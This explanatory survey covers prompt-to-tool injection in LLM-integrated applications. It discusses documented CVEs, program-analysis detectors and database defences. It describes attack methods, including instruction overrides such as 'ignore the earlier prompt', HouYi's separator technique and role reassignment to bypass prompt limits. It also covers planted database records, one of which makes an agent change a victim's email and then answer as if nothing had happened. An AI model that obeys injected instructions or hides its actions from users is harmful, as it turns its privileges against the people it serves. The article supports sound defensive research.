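# How Prompt Injection Reaches Tool Calls in LLM-Integrated Applications, and How Program Analysis Detects It

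## What is prompt-to-tool injection?

Prompt-to-tool injection is a security vulnerability in software that acts on the output of a large language model. Such software puts text into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, and acts on the reply, for example by running code, querying a database or sending an email. The software is vulnerable if an attacker can influence text in the prompt and the model's reply determines a sensitive operation or its arguments. The attacker needs no access to the database or the mail server, because the program carries out the operation with its own permissions.

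Researchers call this kind of software an LLM-integrated application. Developers usually build agent programs on a framework such as LangGraph or CrewAI. In these programs, the model also chooses which operations to call, one after another, until the task is done. Prompt-to-tool injection combines two problems that can each occur alone. The first is the injection flaw long familiar to web developers, in which a program treats an attacker's data as a command. The second is specific to language models, which may follow an instruction that appears anywhere in the prompt.

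### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the application specifies which operations are available and what their inputs look like, and the model determines when to call them.

1. The program sends the model a prompt together with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema for its arguments.
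2. The model returns either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
3. The program reads the request and runs the matching function with those arguments.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then answers, or requests another tool.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same exchange in five steps. Some tools, such as web search, may run on the model provider's servers, in which case step 3 happens outside the application's code.

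Harm occurs in step 3, because an ordinary function runs there with whatever rights the developer gave the program. Step 4 is easier to overlook, but it puts the tool result into the prompt alongside the developer's instructions, and that result can be a web page or database record that a stranger wrote.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the application's user types the hostile instruction. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) credits the first demonstration to Perez and Ribeiro, who showed in 2022 that a short instruction to ignore the earlier prompt could override the developer's instructions.

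Real applications were harder to attack. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tried the known tricks on ten commercial services and had partial success on two. Some services gave the user's text to the model as material to analyse, so instructions in it had less effect than they would in a question. Others required fixed formats, or worked through several steps under a time limit. The team then built HouYi, an attack method modelled on SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into a form field. HouYi uses an application's replies to infer what it does, adds text meant to separate the developer's prompt from what follows, and revises the attempt based on the response. Of 36 applications, 31 proved susceptible, and ten vendors confirmed the findings. The team stressed that attackers could gain the application's hidden prompt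 and use the model at the vendor's expense. These results are good evidence that user text could override a developer's prompt in 2023, but much weaker evidence about attacks on databases or command shells.

The HouYi team left poisoned outside content out of its threat model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) had studied this kind of attack a few months earlier in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They started from the premise that an application that retrieves documents blurs the line between data and instructions. An attacker can leave text on a web page for a search to retrieve, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, place it in a code repository, or trick a user into pasting it. Instructions on a page open beside Bing's chat sidebar worked even when a human reader could not see them.

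Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. They argued that retrieved text could act like arbitrary code and control whether and how the application called other services. Their demonstrations are qualitative, showing that the attacks can work but not how often they succeed.

An injection counts as prompt-to-tool only if the model's output determines what a sensitive tool does, so an injection that just makes a chatbot print nonsense doesn't qualify.

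### A ten-line example

Suppose a company gives its support staff an LLM assistant. An employee types a question about a customer's ticket, the program loads the ticket, and the model may query the customer database before it answers. The program is hypothetical, and its code is simplified Python.

```
 1  def assist(question, ticket_id):                   # SOURCE: the user's text
 2      ticket = load_ticket(ticket_id)                # SOURCE: a customer's text
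 3      messages = [TEMPLATE.format(question, ticket)]
 4      while True:
 5          reply = model(messages, tools=[QUERY_DB])  # MODEL CALL
 6          if reply.tool_call is None:
 7              return reply.text
 8          sql = reply.tool_call.arguments["sql"]     # no SANITIZER, no GUARD
 9          rows = db.execute(sql)                     # SINK
10          messages += [reply, rows]                  # result re-enters the prompt
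```

A source is a point where untrusted data enters the program. Lines 1 and 2 are sources of data from different people. Line 10 can also be a source, because the rows may contain an instruction that a customer entered as a name or address.

A sink is an operation that does harm if attacker data controls it. Here the sink is line 9, which sends a query to the database.

A sanitizer is code that makes data safe for a given sink. A function that escapes HTML, for example, protects a browser but not a database. The developer could have put a function between lines 8 and 9 that rejects everything except a read of the current customer's own rows. The standard remedy for SQL injection is to fix the command in advance and let outside data fill only marked slots. That does not fit line 9, because the model writes the whole command.

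The program has no guard, meaning a check or approval step that can stop a tool call, such as a dialog in which the employee approves each query.

### Two attackers

The malicious user controls `question`. In the example, this user is an employee or someone who has taken over an employee's account. The account can read tickets but not payment records. The attack gives the user the rights that the program's database connection has and the account lacks.

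Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, measured how large that difference can be. They used the popular LangChain framework to build a job marketplace with a chatbot, in a program hardly longer than the one above. The chatbot's database connection could read and write every table. With LangChain's default prompt, plain requests could delete a table, alter another person's record or list all the users, and each attack succeeded in all 30 runs. When the researchers added restrictions to the prompt, direct attacks still got past them every time.

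The third party controls `ticket`. Anyone who can file a support request can do this, even without an account on the assistant. The query runs in an employee's session, on a system that the attacker could not otherwise reach. But the attacker has to wait until somebody opens the ticket, and the reply appears on the employee's screen, not the attacker's. Stealing data therefore requires a second channel, such as a tool that sends email, but deleting or changing data does not.

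Pedro and colleagues tested this position too, by planting text in a database record that other users' questions would retrieve. One record made the simpler version of the chatbot give a false answer in every run, and the agent version in 60% of runs. Another made the agent version execute a series of injected queries in every run. The simpler version could not do this because it allows only one query per question.

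These rates are for a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023 and should not be applied to current models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran five attack scenarios against seven models in their own test application, trying to make the server send web requests chosen by the attacker. Susceptibility varied substantially between models. They attribute the flaw to the application's architecture and say the model determines how likely an attacker is to exploit it. In some settings they call the model a confused deputy, the security term for a component that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. If they are right, a better model makes the ticket assistant harder to attack but does not remove the flaw in line 9.

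*TaintP2X* (He, Wang et al., 2026) divides attackers differently, into remote ones who use a network interface and local ones who plant prompts in files that the agent reads. The example doesn't fit this division neatly, because the person who wrote the ticket is remote but never talks to the assistant.

### The vocabulary of program analysis

A flaw is "taint-style" when untrusted input from a source can flow into a sensitive operation, called a sink. Taint analysis looks for such flaws by marking data from a source as tainted and tracking it through the program to see whether it can reach a sink without passing through an adequate sanitizer. Dynamic taint analysis does this while the program runs, whereas static taint analysis uses only the code and so can cover paths that no test exercised. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) gives the earlier tools TaintDroid and FlowDroid as examples of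 the dynamic and static forms, respectively.

A static analyser first builds several representations of the program. The call graph records which functions may call which others. In the example, `assist` calls `load_ticket`, `model` and `db.execute`. The control-flow graph records which statements may run after which others. Here it branches at line 6 and loops back from line 10 to line 4. A guard would appear as a branch before line 9. Data flow describes how values move through the program. The text in `ticket` passes into `messages` at line 3, and `sql` passes into the database at line 9.

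For many library functions, an analyser relies on a dataflow summary, which describes which inputs can influence which outputs, instead of the function's code. In the summary for `format` at line 3, every argument reaches the result, so the analyser can propagate the taint on `ticket` into the prompt.

The analyser does not run the program, so it cannot know which branch a given run will take. Analysers therefore usually over-approximate, which means they count every behaviour the program might permit. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that this applies to agents because the model decides at run time whether to call a tool or hand the task to another agent, so no analyser can predict a single sequence of steps. Over-approximation avoids misses but causes false alarms.

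Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 of their tool's reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities, a precision of 73%. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that a tool reports. The tool built by He and colleagues found 27 of the 35 known vulnerabilities they had assembled, a recall of 77.1%. Recall is harder to trust because nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in real software, and a set of known ones may favour the kinds that are easy to find.

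### Names for the same flaw

Researchers have not settled on a name for prompt-to-tool injection. *LLM4Shell* (Liu and Li, 2024), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, covered prompts that lead an application to execute code on its server. The talk was based on *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), where RCE stands for remote code execution. This Liu and Deng are not the Liu and Deng of the HouYi team. According to the paper, the attacker's whole input can be natural language, and many different wordings can yield the same code, which makes filtering at the prompt a poor defence.

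Pedro et al. coined "prompt-to-SQL" for injection where the sink is a database. He et al. generalised LLM4Shell and prompt-to-SQL into "prompt-to-anything" injection, where the sink may be any sensitive function that receives model output without proper validation. Wang et al. use "prompt-to-tool" for all of this earlier work and apply it to agent programs, where the sink is a privileged tool. By these definitions, the ticket assistant is an example of prompt-to-SQL, prompt-to-anything and prompt-to-tool injection, but not of LLM4Shell.

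Researchers also use other names. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use LLM2X, where X is a classic web vulnerability, and exclude code execution. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities", and its benchmark of 116 vulnerabilities also includes flaws in the wider LLM ecosystem. These differences in scope make counts from different studies hard to compare.

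The official catalogues do not resolve the matter. In July 2024, MITRE added "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output" (*CWE-1426*) to its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software flaw. The entry covers products that use a generative model and do not sufficiently check its output against their security, content or privacy policy. He and colleagues cite it as the class that describes the vulnerabilities they study. However, MITRE discourages analysts from assigning CWE-1426 to real vulnerabilities and directs them to the underlying flaw instead: CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection, CWE-94 (code injection) where model output goes straight into a component that executes code, and CWE-116 where the product should have escaped the output.

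MITRE reasons that many of these cases look like ordinary injection, except that the dangerous input comes from the model and not directly from the attacker. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text and later builds a query from it. As a result, a search by CWE-1426 finds few vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three under that number, one of them in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code.

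Practitioners more often encounter the problem in the risk list from OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP's entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares the flaw to giving users indirect access to additional functionality, because prompt input can control what the model writes.

### The model has no code to read

MITRE's comparison with second-order injection is accurate for the sink but not for the middle of the path. In second-order injection, a program stores text in a database and reads the same text back, so an analyser can follow it. Line 5 of the ticket assistant has no such match between input and output for an analyser to follow.

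Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write a model call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

where T is the prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the values that the program inserts into it, M is the model and o is the output. In the example's first model call, p₁ is `question`, p₂ is `ticket` and o is `reply`. The analyser needs to know which of the inserted values can influence o. For an ordinary function it would read the body or consult a dataflow summary. A model is a very large set of numerical weights, with no statements that map one input to one output, and nobody has supplied a summary.

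One fixed summary would not be enough either. Xu and colleagues observe that a model may copy an inserted value word for word, paraphrase it, compress it, reduce it to a single decision or ignore it, and that it can treat the same value differently under another template.

An analyser can therefore make one of two crude assumptions. If it assumes that no taint passes through the model, the taint on `ticket` stops at line 5 and the analyser reports the ticket assistant as clean. According to Xu and colleagues, established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep lose the flow this way because they treat the model's return value as opaque and do not mark it as a source. If the analyser assumes that all taint passes through, it catches line 9 but also raises a false alarm on a program that asks the model to rate a ticket's urgency from one to five and stores the digit. TaintP2X, by He and colleagues,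 treats the model's output as the source and then tries to discard the false alarms.

The ten lines above contain a visible call to `db.execute`, but in an agent framework, the developer often just lists the tools when creating the agent, and the framework calls them. An ordinary call graph may therefore show no edge from agent to tool. Wang and colleagues recover these edges in what they call an agent dependency graph. Even when the graph includes these edges, the attacker's words may not appear in any argument. If the assistant had one tool that closes a ticket and another that refunds the customer, both limited to the ticket on screen, a hostile ticket could cause harm by influencing which tool the assistant calls.

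## Which vulnerabilities of this kind have been documented?

The best-documented cases resemble line 9 of the ticket assistant, where the model writes a whole command and the program runs it. Public databases give each vulnerability a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. Research papers also list CVE numbers in tables, but these tables contain mistakes, so the official record is more reliable for checking which product has the flaw and whether a language model is involved.

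### Code execution

In early 2023, LangChain included a component, `LLMMathChain`, for answering math questions written in plain English. It asked the model to write Python code to compute the answer, then ran the code. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as vulnerable to prompt injection that executes arbitrary code.

According to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the user's question went into a prompt template, the model returned code, and the component passed that code to an interpreter with full access to Python. The design relied on the template to keep the model to mathematics. Instead of asking a question, NVIDIA's team entered an order that contained code. The model repeated the code, and the program ran it and displayed the contents of a file.

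Several parties found this flaw independently. The first public report reached LangChain on 30 January 2023 and two more followed in February, but the CVE record dates from April. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8, and version 0.0.141 blocked the exploit that NVIDIA had used. Elsewhere in the library, `PALChain` had the same design. It also had the model write Python to solve word problems, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) describes the same route from prompt to Python's `exec` function.

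The path in Vanna, a Python library that lets people query a database in English, is longer because it runs through the model twice. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) sets it out:

1. The user's question enters through a function called `ask`, and the model turns it into an SQL query.
2. Vanna runs the query.
3. Vanna puts the question, the text of the query and the column types of the result into a second prompt, which asks the model for Python code to draw a chart.
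4. Vanna passes that code to `exec`.

JFrog's researchers expected to find SQL injection but found a worse problem in the chart generation. A plain instruction in the question failed at step 2, because the model followed it and the database rejected the reply as invalid SQL. The researchers then asked for a valid, harmless query that contained an instruction as quoted text. The query ran, its text entered the second prompt, and the model put the researchers' Python ahead of the chart code. A function named `_sanitize_plotly_code` processed the code but did not stop it from reaching `exec`, so an analyser that recognised sanitizers by name would have wrongly marked this path as safe.

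JFrog's *JFSA-2024-001034449* (2024), the formal advisory for CVE-2024-5565, scores the flaw at 8.1 and notes that the chart feature is on by default. The maintainer responded by publishing a guide to hardening an installation.

In a third case, the developer did add a check before `exec`. AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow program ComfyUI, also runs Python that a model writes from a user's request, but it first checks the code against a list of forbidden names, such as `eval` and `os`. He et al. got the model to write code that opened a file using a method missing from the list, and the program created the file on the host machine.

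### Database queries

A text-to-SQL feature is easier to attack because its purpose is to turn English into database commands. According to *CVE-2024-23751*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), five components of LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, have such a flaw in versions up to 0.9.34. In NVD's example, a short English request makes the program delete a table of student records. The request needs no trick wording, but the database connection must have permission to delete tables. Version 0.9.34 is the last one listed as vulnerable, but that doesn't show that the next version fixed the flaw.

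LangChain's `GraphCypherQAChain` does similar work for graph databases, which store data as nodes and the links between them. NVD's *CVE-2024-8309* lists severe consequences for version 0.2.5, including data theft, deletion of all data in the database and breaches between customers who share a system. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates the impact of the same flaw as low because LangChain's documentation already requires developers to restrict access, and because an attacker needs an exposed endpoint that accepts user input. The low rating therefore suits an installation whose developer followed the documentation, but NVD's description is more accurate if the developer gave the connection full rights and put the chatbot on a public website.

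He and colleagues list CVE-2025-27135 as a flaw in LangChain, but GitHub's *CVE-2025-27135* (2025) places it in RAGFlow, an engine that retrieves documents for a model to use. In versions up to 0.15.1, a RAGFlow component extracts an SQL statement from its input and sends it directly to the database. No patched version existed when GitHub published the record. GitHub's description does not mention a model, so the claim that a prompt can reach this query rests on the classification by He and colleagues.

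### Files

The open-source coding agent Devika has several recorded flaws that expose files. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-5821* describes one in which a user asks for a file but misspells its name. The agent corrects the spelling and returns the contents of the real file, such as the server's list of user accounts. A filter that searched requests for forbidden file names would miss this attack because the correct name first appears in the model's output.

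*CVE-2024-6331* (2024), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another way prompt injection can make Devika read local files. It attributes the problem to Devika's settings for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which turned off the model's filters for hate speech and harassment. That diagnosis is doubtful, because a request to read a system file contains neither, and turning the filters back on would not add a check before the file operation.

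He and colleagues also documented an attack that writes a file through gpt-engineer, a program that takes a goal in plain English, lets the model choose which files to change, and applies the model's edits. To keep the edits inside a working directory, gpt-engineer adds that directory's name to the front of each path. But a path can include steps up to a parent directory, and the operating system follows them only after gpt-engineer has added the prefix, so an edit can land outside the working directory. The researchers got the model to supply such a path and created a file in the administrator's home directory. They recommend resolving each path before checking where it leads, and having a person approve each change.

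### Web requests

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server may have access to internal systems that the attacker cannot reach.

CVE-2023-32786 affects LangChain's `APIChain`, which gives the model a description of a web service and the user's question, then fetches whatever address the model returns. NVIDIA's team wrote a question that declared a new query and named an address outside the intended service, and the model returned that address. The flaw was still present in version 0.0.193 when NVIDIA wrote about it. NVIDIA reported that the latest version of the core library no longer contained the component, but He and colleagues list the same flaw against version 0.0.327. If their entry is right, the vulnerable code stayed in the library, or returned to it, after the announced removal.

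Quivr, an application for asking questions about one's own documents, is a weaker example, although He and colleagues include it among their known cases. NVD's *CVE-2024-5885* describes a lack of controls when Quivr 0.0.236 crawls a website, which lets a user reach internal servers and cloud credential services. The flaw is serious, but the description doesn't show that model output determines the address, and a user who submits an internal address to a crawler doesn't need a model.

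### Shell commands

OpenClaw is a widely used personal AI assistant that can run shell commands. In one of its modes, it keeps a list of approved programs, and the option "allow always" adds a program to the list so that later uses need no approval. CVE-2026-22175 is a flaw in this guard, a kind that the ticket assistant lacks.

Commands often run through a wrapper, a program that starts another program. OpenClaw is designed to store approval only for the program inside the wrapper. GitHub's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026) reports that OpenClaw did not recognise BusyBox and Toybox, which pack many small utilities, including a shell, into a single file. If someone chose "allow always" for one harmless command run through BusyBox, OpenClaw stored approval for BusyBox, and any later command run through it passed the check. Version 2026.2.23, released in February 2026, recognises these wrappers,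 ties approval to the inner program, and does not rely on a stored approval when it cannot safely tell what the wrapper contains.

Xu and colleagues describe the model's role in the attack. In their account, an attacker's message enters the prompt, the model turns it into a tool call, and OpenClaw runs the command and leaks the machine's password file. Given the conditions in the advisory, the attack also requires that OpenClaw is in the mode with the approved list and that someone has already approved a command in one of these wrappers, which excludes many installations.

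GitHub rates the flaw moderate, but the official CVE record, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-22175* (2026), rates it high, at 7.1. VulnCheck gives the flaw this score under two versions of the scoring system, but assumed no loss of confidential data in one and a high loss in the other. The record also includes a March 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had no evidence of exploitation.

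### What the maintainers changed

Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, sort developers' responses into six strategies:

- a security notice to users;
- a move of the risky code to an experimental package, with a disclaimer of responsibility;
- removal of the feature;
- filtering of unsafe input;
- isolation, for example in a container;
- a safer rewrite.

LangChain's maintainers patched the exploit against the maths component, then removed the vulnerable chains from the core library and announced a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, for such code. Programs that stay on an older version keep the flaws. If Vanna's hardening guide, a security notice, was the only change, a developer who never reads it still has a program that runs model-written Python by default. Shen and colleagues' category of flaws that remain exploitable under improper configuration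 fits Vanna well.

OpenClaw's maintainers could make a narrower repair because the flaw was a bug in an existing approval check. Vanna had no such check, and it draws charts by running Python that the model writes, so a complete fix means confining that code or replacing the feature. This may be why developers so often respond to this kind of flaw by adding warnings or moving the affected code elsewhere.

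### Who triggers the flaw

Shen and colleagues distinguish the same two attackers as the ticket example, and say the third party may control model services, among other things.

In nearly all these cases, the attacker is the user. The hostile text enters as a maths question in LangChain, a question about data in Vanna, an English query in LlamaIndex and a request for a file in Devika. As with the ticket assistant, the attack does harm only if the program has rights that the user lacks. Someone who runs LangChain's maths component on their own laptop can already execute Python there, but on a public website the same component lets every visitor execute Python on the company's server.

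OpenClaw is harder to classify because the advisory and the CVE record concern the approval check and do not specify where the command comes from. Xu and colleagues describe an "attacker-controlled" message, which for a personal assistant makes most sense if it comes from someone other than the owner. VulnCheck's scores assume an attacker with low-level privileges and no action by a victim, but this does not establish the command's source either.

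None of the official descriptions of these flaws mentions content planted by a third party. In principle, a vulnerable sink is equally dangerous whoever supplies the hostile text, but a third party may have no way to get text to it. For example, Vanna's chart prompt includes the names and types of the query result's columns but not its rows. The user who asks the question can insert text into that prompt directly, but someone who can only add a row to the database cannot.

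In the gpt-engineer code that He and colleagues print, the program puts a file's contents into the prompt that asks for edits, so text planted in the file could influence what the model writes there. By that point, the program has already used the user's goal to set the file's location. Planted text could therefore corrupt a file in the project but would not let the attacker reach files outside the working directory. This inference comes from a simplified listing, and He and colleagues demonstrated only the attack through the user's goal.

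Third-party cases may be more common in practice than their small number in this group suggests, because they are harder to prove. A researcher can prove a flaw in a library with one hostile request, but proving that a stranger's document can trigger it usually requires a complete application with real data sources. Cases that involve tool servers or automated GitHub workflows more often include outside text in the input.

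### How common are these flaws?

Three studies have counted vulnerabilities in this kind of software. Shen and colleagues studied popular agent applications. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) uses GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers the wider chain of open-source software around language models.

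| Study | Vulnerabilities counted | Figure closest to prompt-to-tool injection |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 221 in 50 applications | 52 in which model output became a tool's argument without proper filtering |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 advisories, 100 of them labelled by hand | 18 labelled prompt injection and 20 labelled excessive agency |
| *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* | 529 in 77 projects | 98 specific to language models |

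The figure of 52 is the most useful because it counts the flaw itself. These cases make up 24% of the 221 flaws and form the largest of the 16 root-cause categories that Shen and colleagues distinguish. In another 15 cases, user input reached a tool's arguments directly, so among flaws in tools, the route through the model was more than three times as common. However, 95 flaws were in the user interface, with causes including missing permission checks and conventional web vulnerabilities.

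Shen and colleagues studied the 50 applications with the most stars on GitHub, so their results may not hold for obscure or private software. They searched project advisories and ordinary bug reports as well as the CVE database, which let them find flaws that developers had fixed without announcing them. Code injection was the most common type, with 48 cases, and the most severe, with an average severity score of 9.24. The researchers reclassified every flaw themselves because they found overlaps, gaps and errors in the official labels, such as a code-injection flaw labelled as missing authorisation.

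Shifat and colleagues searched advisories for terms such as "llm" and "langchain", then checked the 133 affected packages by hand. They excluded 35 of the 295 advisories because the packages were unrelated to language models. They drew 100 of the remaining 260 at random, and two authors labelled each using the categories in OWASP's risk list. The most common label, applied to 44 advisories, was supply chain, which covers compromised or vulnerable models, data and dependencies. "Excessive agency" means a model has more autonomy or permissions than is safe. Because 37 advisories received more than one label, the 18 and the 20 in the table may overlap. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the 18% figure by about six percentage points in either direction.

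The team found no new type of coding error specific to language models. Code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of stored data were the most common, as they might be in other software. But the advisories have no field to record whether a model was involved. For instance, a flaw in the package spacy-llm is listed only as code injection, although Shifat and colleagues describe a route to it through prompt templates and model-generated content. MITRE also advises filing such flaws under the underlying weakness, so anyone who wants to count them has to read the advisories one by one.

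In the supply-chain study, 98 flaws, or 19% of the total, are specific to language models. Prompt injection makes up a similar share of the GitHub sample, 18%, but the similarity means little because the two categories are different. The studies may also include some of the same flaws, so their totals can't simply be added. In both studies, most of the recorded vulnerabilities in this software are of familiar kinds.

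A list of CVE numbers can count the same flaw more than once. Tong Liu independently found the Vanna chart flaw and reported it through the bug-bounty platform Huntr, where it became CVE-2024-5826. JFrog treats this as the same vulnerability as CVE-2024-5565, but He and colleagues count both among their 35 known cases. Their list also includes two LangChain entries, CVE-2023-36095 and CVE-2023-38896, that may describe one underlying problem. GitLab cites the same two code changes for both, although its *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) names one more affected function.

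Of the 35 cases, 22 are code injection. Once the RAGFlow entry is corrected, 23 are in LangChain (including its experimental package), LlamaIndex or Vanna. A detector that handles those three libraries well could therefore achieve high recall on this list and still miss many flaws in other software.

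## How did the first studies find them?

LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vanna dominate the list of known cases partly because researchers looked there first. Several of those CVE numbers came from LLMSmith, a tool that Liu and colleagues built to search 11 frameworks for ways to execute code. In two other early studies, Pedro and colleagues attacked chatbots that query databases, and a tool called AgentFuzz tested complete agents. In all three studies, the researchers ran the model and observed the result rather than trying to work out what passes through a model call like the one at line 5 of the ticket assistant.

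### LLMSmith: working back from the dangerous function

LLMSmith starts with framework functions that a developer might call without realising they lead to code execution. It defines such a function as a vulnerable API if the function takes user input, involves a language model, and eventually executes code from the model's reply or from the input itself.

The obvious way to find these functions is to build a call graph of the whole framework and search it. The team tried this with PyCG, an existing tool for Python, but LangChain has more than 1,600 Python files and PyCG had produced nothing after 24 hours. LLMSmith works backwards instead:

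1. It takes a sink, such as Python's `exec`, and searches the framework's code for files that mention it.
2. It builds a call graph for those files only and finds the functions that call the sink.
3. It treats each caller as the new target and repeats the search.
4. It stops when it reaches a function meant for application developers, or when it finds no more callers.

In LangChain, one search from `exec` ends at `create_csv_agent`, which developers use to let people ask questions about a spreadsheet file. The `_run` method of a Python tool calls `exec`. LangChain's agent code calls `_run` implicitly, through a general mechanism for running whichever tool the agent has, so a search for the method's name doesn't find the caller. LLMSmith therefore looks up related classes, finds where the program creates an object of the right class, and continues from there. It handled six of the eight implicit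 calls the team counted.

A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that a user's input reaches the code that runs. LLMSmith does no data-flow analysis, which keeps it fast, and the researchers checked each chain by hand. LLMSmith extracted 51 chains in under a minute, while PyCG extracted 13. One of the 51 was wrong, and 44 allowed an attacker to execute arbitrary code. In the other six, the attacker could not control what reached the sink, or the framework had a protection. Auto-GPT, for example, ran the code in a separate container.

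The team counted 20 vulnerabilities in 10 of the 11 frameworks, and developers confirmed 17 of them. Nineteen allow code execution, and the other lets an attacker read and write files. Three of the 20 are ordinary software flaws, because the attack starts with an uploaded file or a direct web request instead of a prompt.

Of the 17 that begin with a prompt, 11 needed extra wording to overcome the framework's template or the model's refusals. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data, puts the user's question inside a long description of the table. The template was not designed as a defence, but the team found that short hostile instructions often failed there and more insistent wording worked. PandasAI also had a custom sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, which the team escaped using Python's built-in features.

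### From frameworks to deployed applications

A flaw in a framework is dangerous only if a deployed application exposes it. To find such applications, the team searched GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions and found 453 repositories. Developers often put the address of a running application in the project's description, so LLMSmith extracted 2,398 web addresses and filtered them down to 157, of which 65 led to applications. After the team removed broken and unsuitable ones, 24 remained. The team found another 27 applications without starting from source code, mostly by searching app directories for keywords from the first group's descriptions.

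LLMSmith then put each application through a series of tests:

- It asks for something simple, to check that the application works.
- It asks for three results that a model can hardly produce without running code, such as the hash of a random string. Two correct answers count as a pass.
- It tries to run a harmless system command. If that fails, it adds wording to overcome the model's restrictions, or code to escape a sandbox.
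- It tries to make the server contact a machine that the team controls.
- It tries to download and run a script that gives the team remote control.

The second test was necessary because some applications returned plausible output for code they had never run. The test would be less reliable today because a model provider may run code on its own servers, so an application could return the right answer without executing anything on the developer's machine.

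LLMSmith successfully attacked 17 of the 51 applications. Sixteen allowed code execution and one allowed SQL injection. The team could take lasting control of the server in 14 cases and gain full administrator rights in four of those. Seven of the 16 code-execution attacks worked with a plain request.

The one-third success rate can't be generalized to all LLM-integrated applications, because the team picked the GitHub group for calling a function they already knew to be dangerous. Attacks succeeded on 14 of those 24 applications, but on only three of the 27 that the team chose from descriptions alone. The 34 failures are also weak evidence of security, because 13 applications were broken and ten could not execute code at all. Only two had a protection that the team could identify, which was to run the generated code in the user's browser instead of on the server.

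The attacker in all these tests is a user, but the attack can also harm other users. The team used code execution to rewrite local copies of vulnerable applications. The altered programs could give other users false answers or send their access keys for the model to the attacker.

### Prompt-to-SQL: attacking from the chat window

LLMSmith reads source code before it attacks, whereas *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with only a web browser and no knowledge of the program's code or database structure. The paper is the published version of the 2023 job-marketplace study and adds real applications and a fuller test of defences.

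The attacker begins by asking the chatbot what tables and columns exist. Neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex did anything to stop the model from revealing this. The attacker then decides on a target query and rewords the request until the chatbot produces it. The team describe seven attacks in three classes:

- With an unrestricted prompt, the plain requests from the 2023 version are enough to delete, change or read data.
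- With a restricted prompt, the user overcomes a ban on changing data by giving the model a new role, and a ban on reading other people's records by claiming to be someone else.
- In an indirect attack, a planted database record either falsifies the answer or makes an agent run further queries. In the team's example, the agent changes a victim's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answers the original question as if nothing had happened.

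Only one of the two indirect attacks, the account takeover, is prompt-to-tool injection. It is the clearest case in these early studies of a third party controlling a database through someone else's session.

The team tried the attacks on seven models. Two open models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run an agent. Every attack worked on the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, although the account takeover was incomplete on Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Both changed the email address but then mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the update. The team attributed this to difficulty with complicated instructions rather than resistance to the attack. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack. Pedro and colleagues could not reproduce the account takeover on it in the 2023 version of their paper, but they could in the published version.

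They then chose five open-source applications and installed them locally. Two security analysts practised on the job marketplace and had up to three hours for each application. Each applicable combination of application, model and attack counted as one scenario, and the analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23.

The applications' code made some attacks impossible. Dataherald blocks queries that write data, which rules out deletion and the account takeover. Na2SQL runs only one query per question, which also rules out the takeover. These restrictions hold whatever the model writes, whereas the team knew of no prompt that could provably withstand every input.

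The team also tried to automate the attacks. They collected 361 hostile prompts written for the job marketplace, of which 75 had worked, and had a model produce variations. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the result and gave it 40 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 11 of the 23 scenarios: nine of the 11 against GPT-3.5 and two of the 12 against GPT-4. The human analysts succeeded in all 12 of the GPT-4 scenarios.

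### What the database defences cost

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into LangShield, a set of extensions to LangChain. Each acts either before the model sees the question, after it writes a query, or before it sees the query's results.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stops | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Allows only queries that read data | Deletion, changes and the account takeover | 0.7 ms |
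| Query rewriting | Limits each query to records the user may see | Reading other people's data | 1.87 ms |
| Data preloading | Puts the user's own data in the prompt in advance | Reading other people's data | None given |
| LLM guard | Has a second model inspect query results | Both indirect attacks | About 430 ms |

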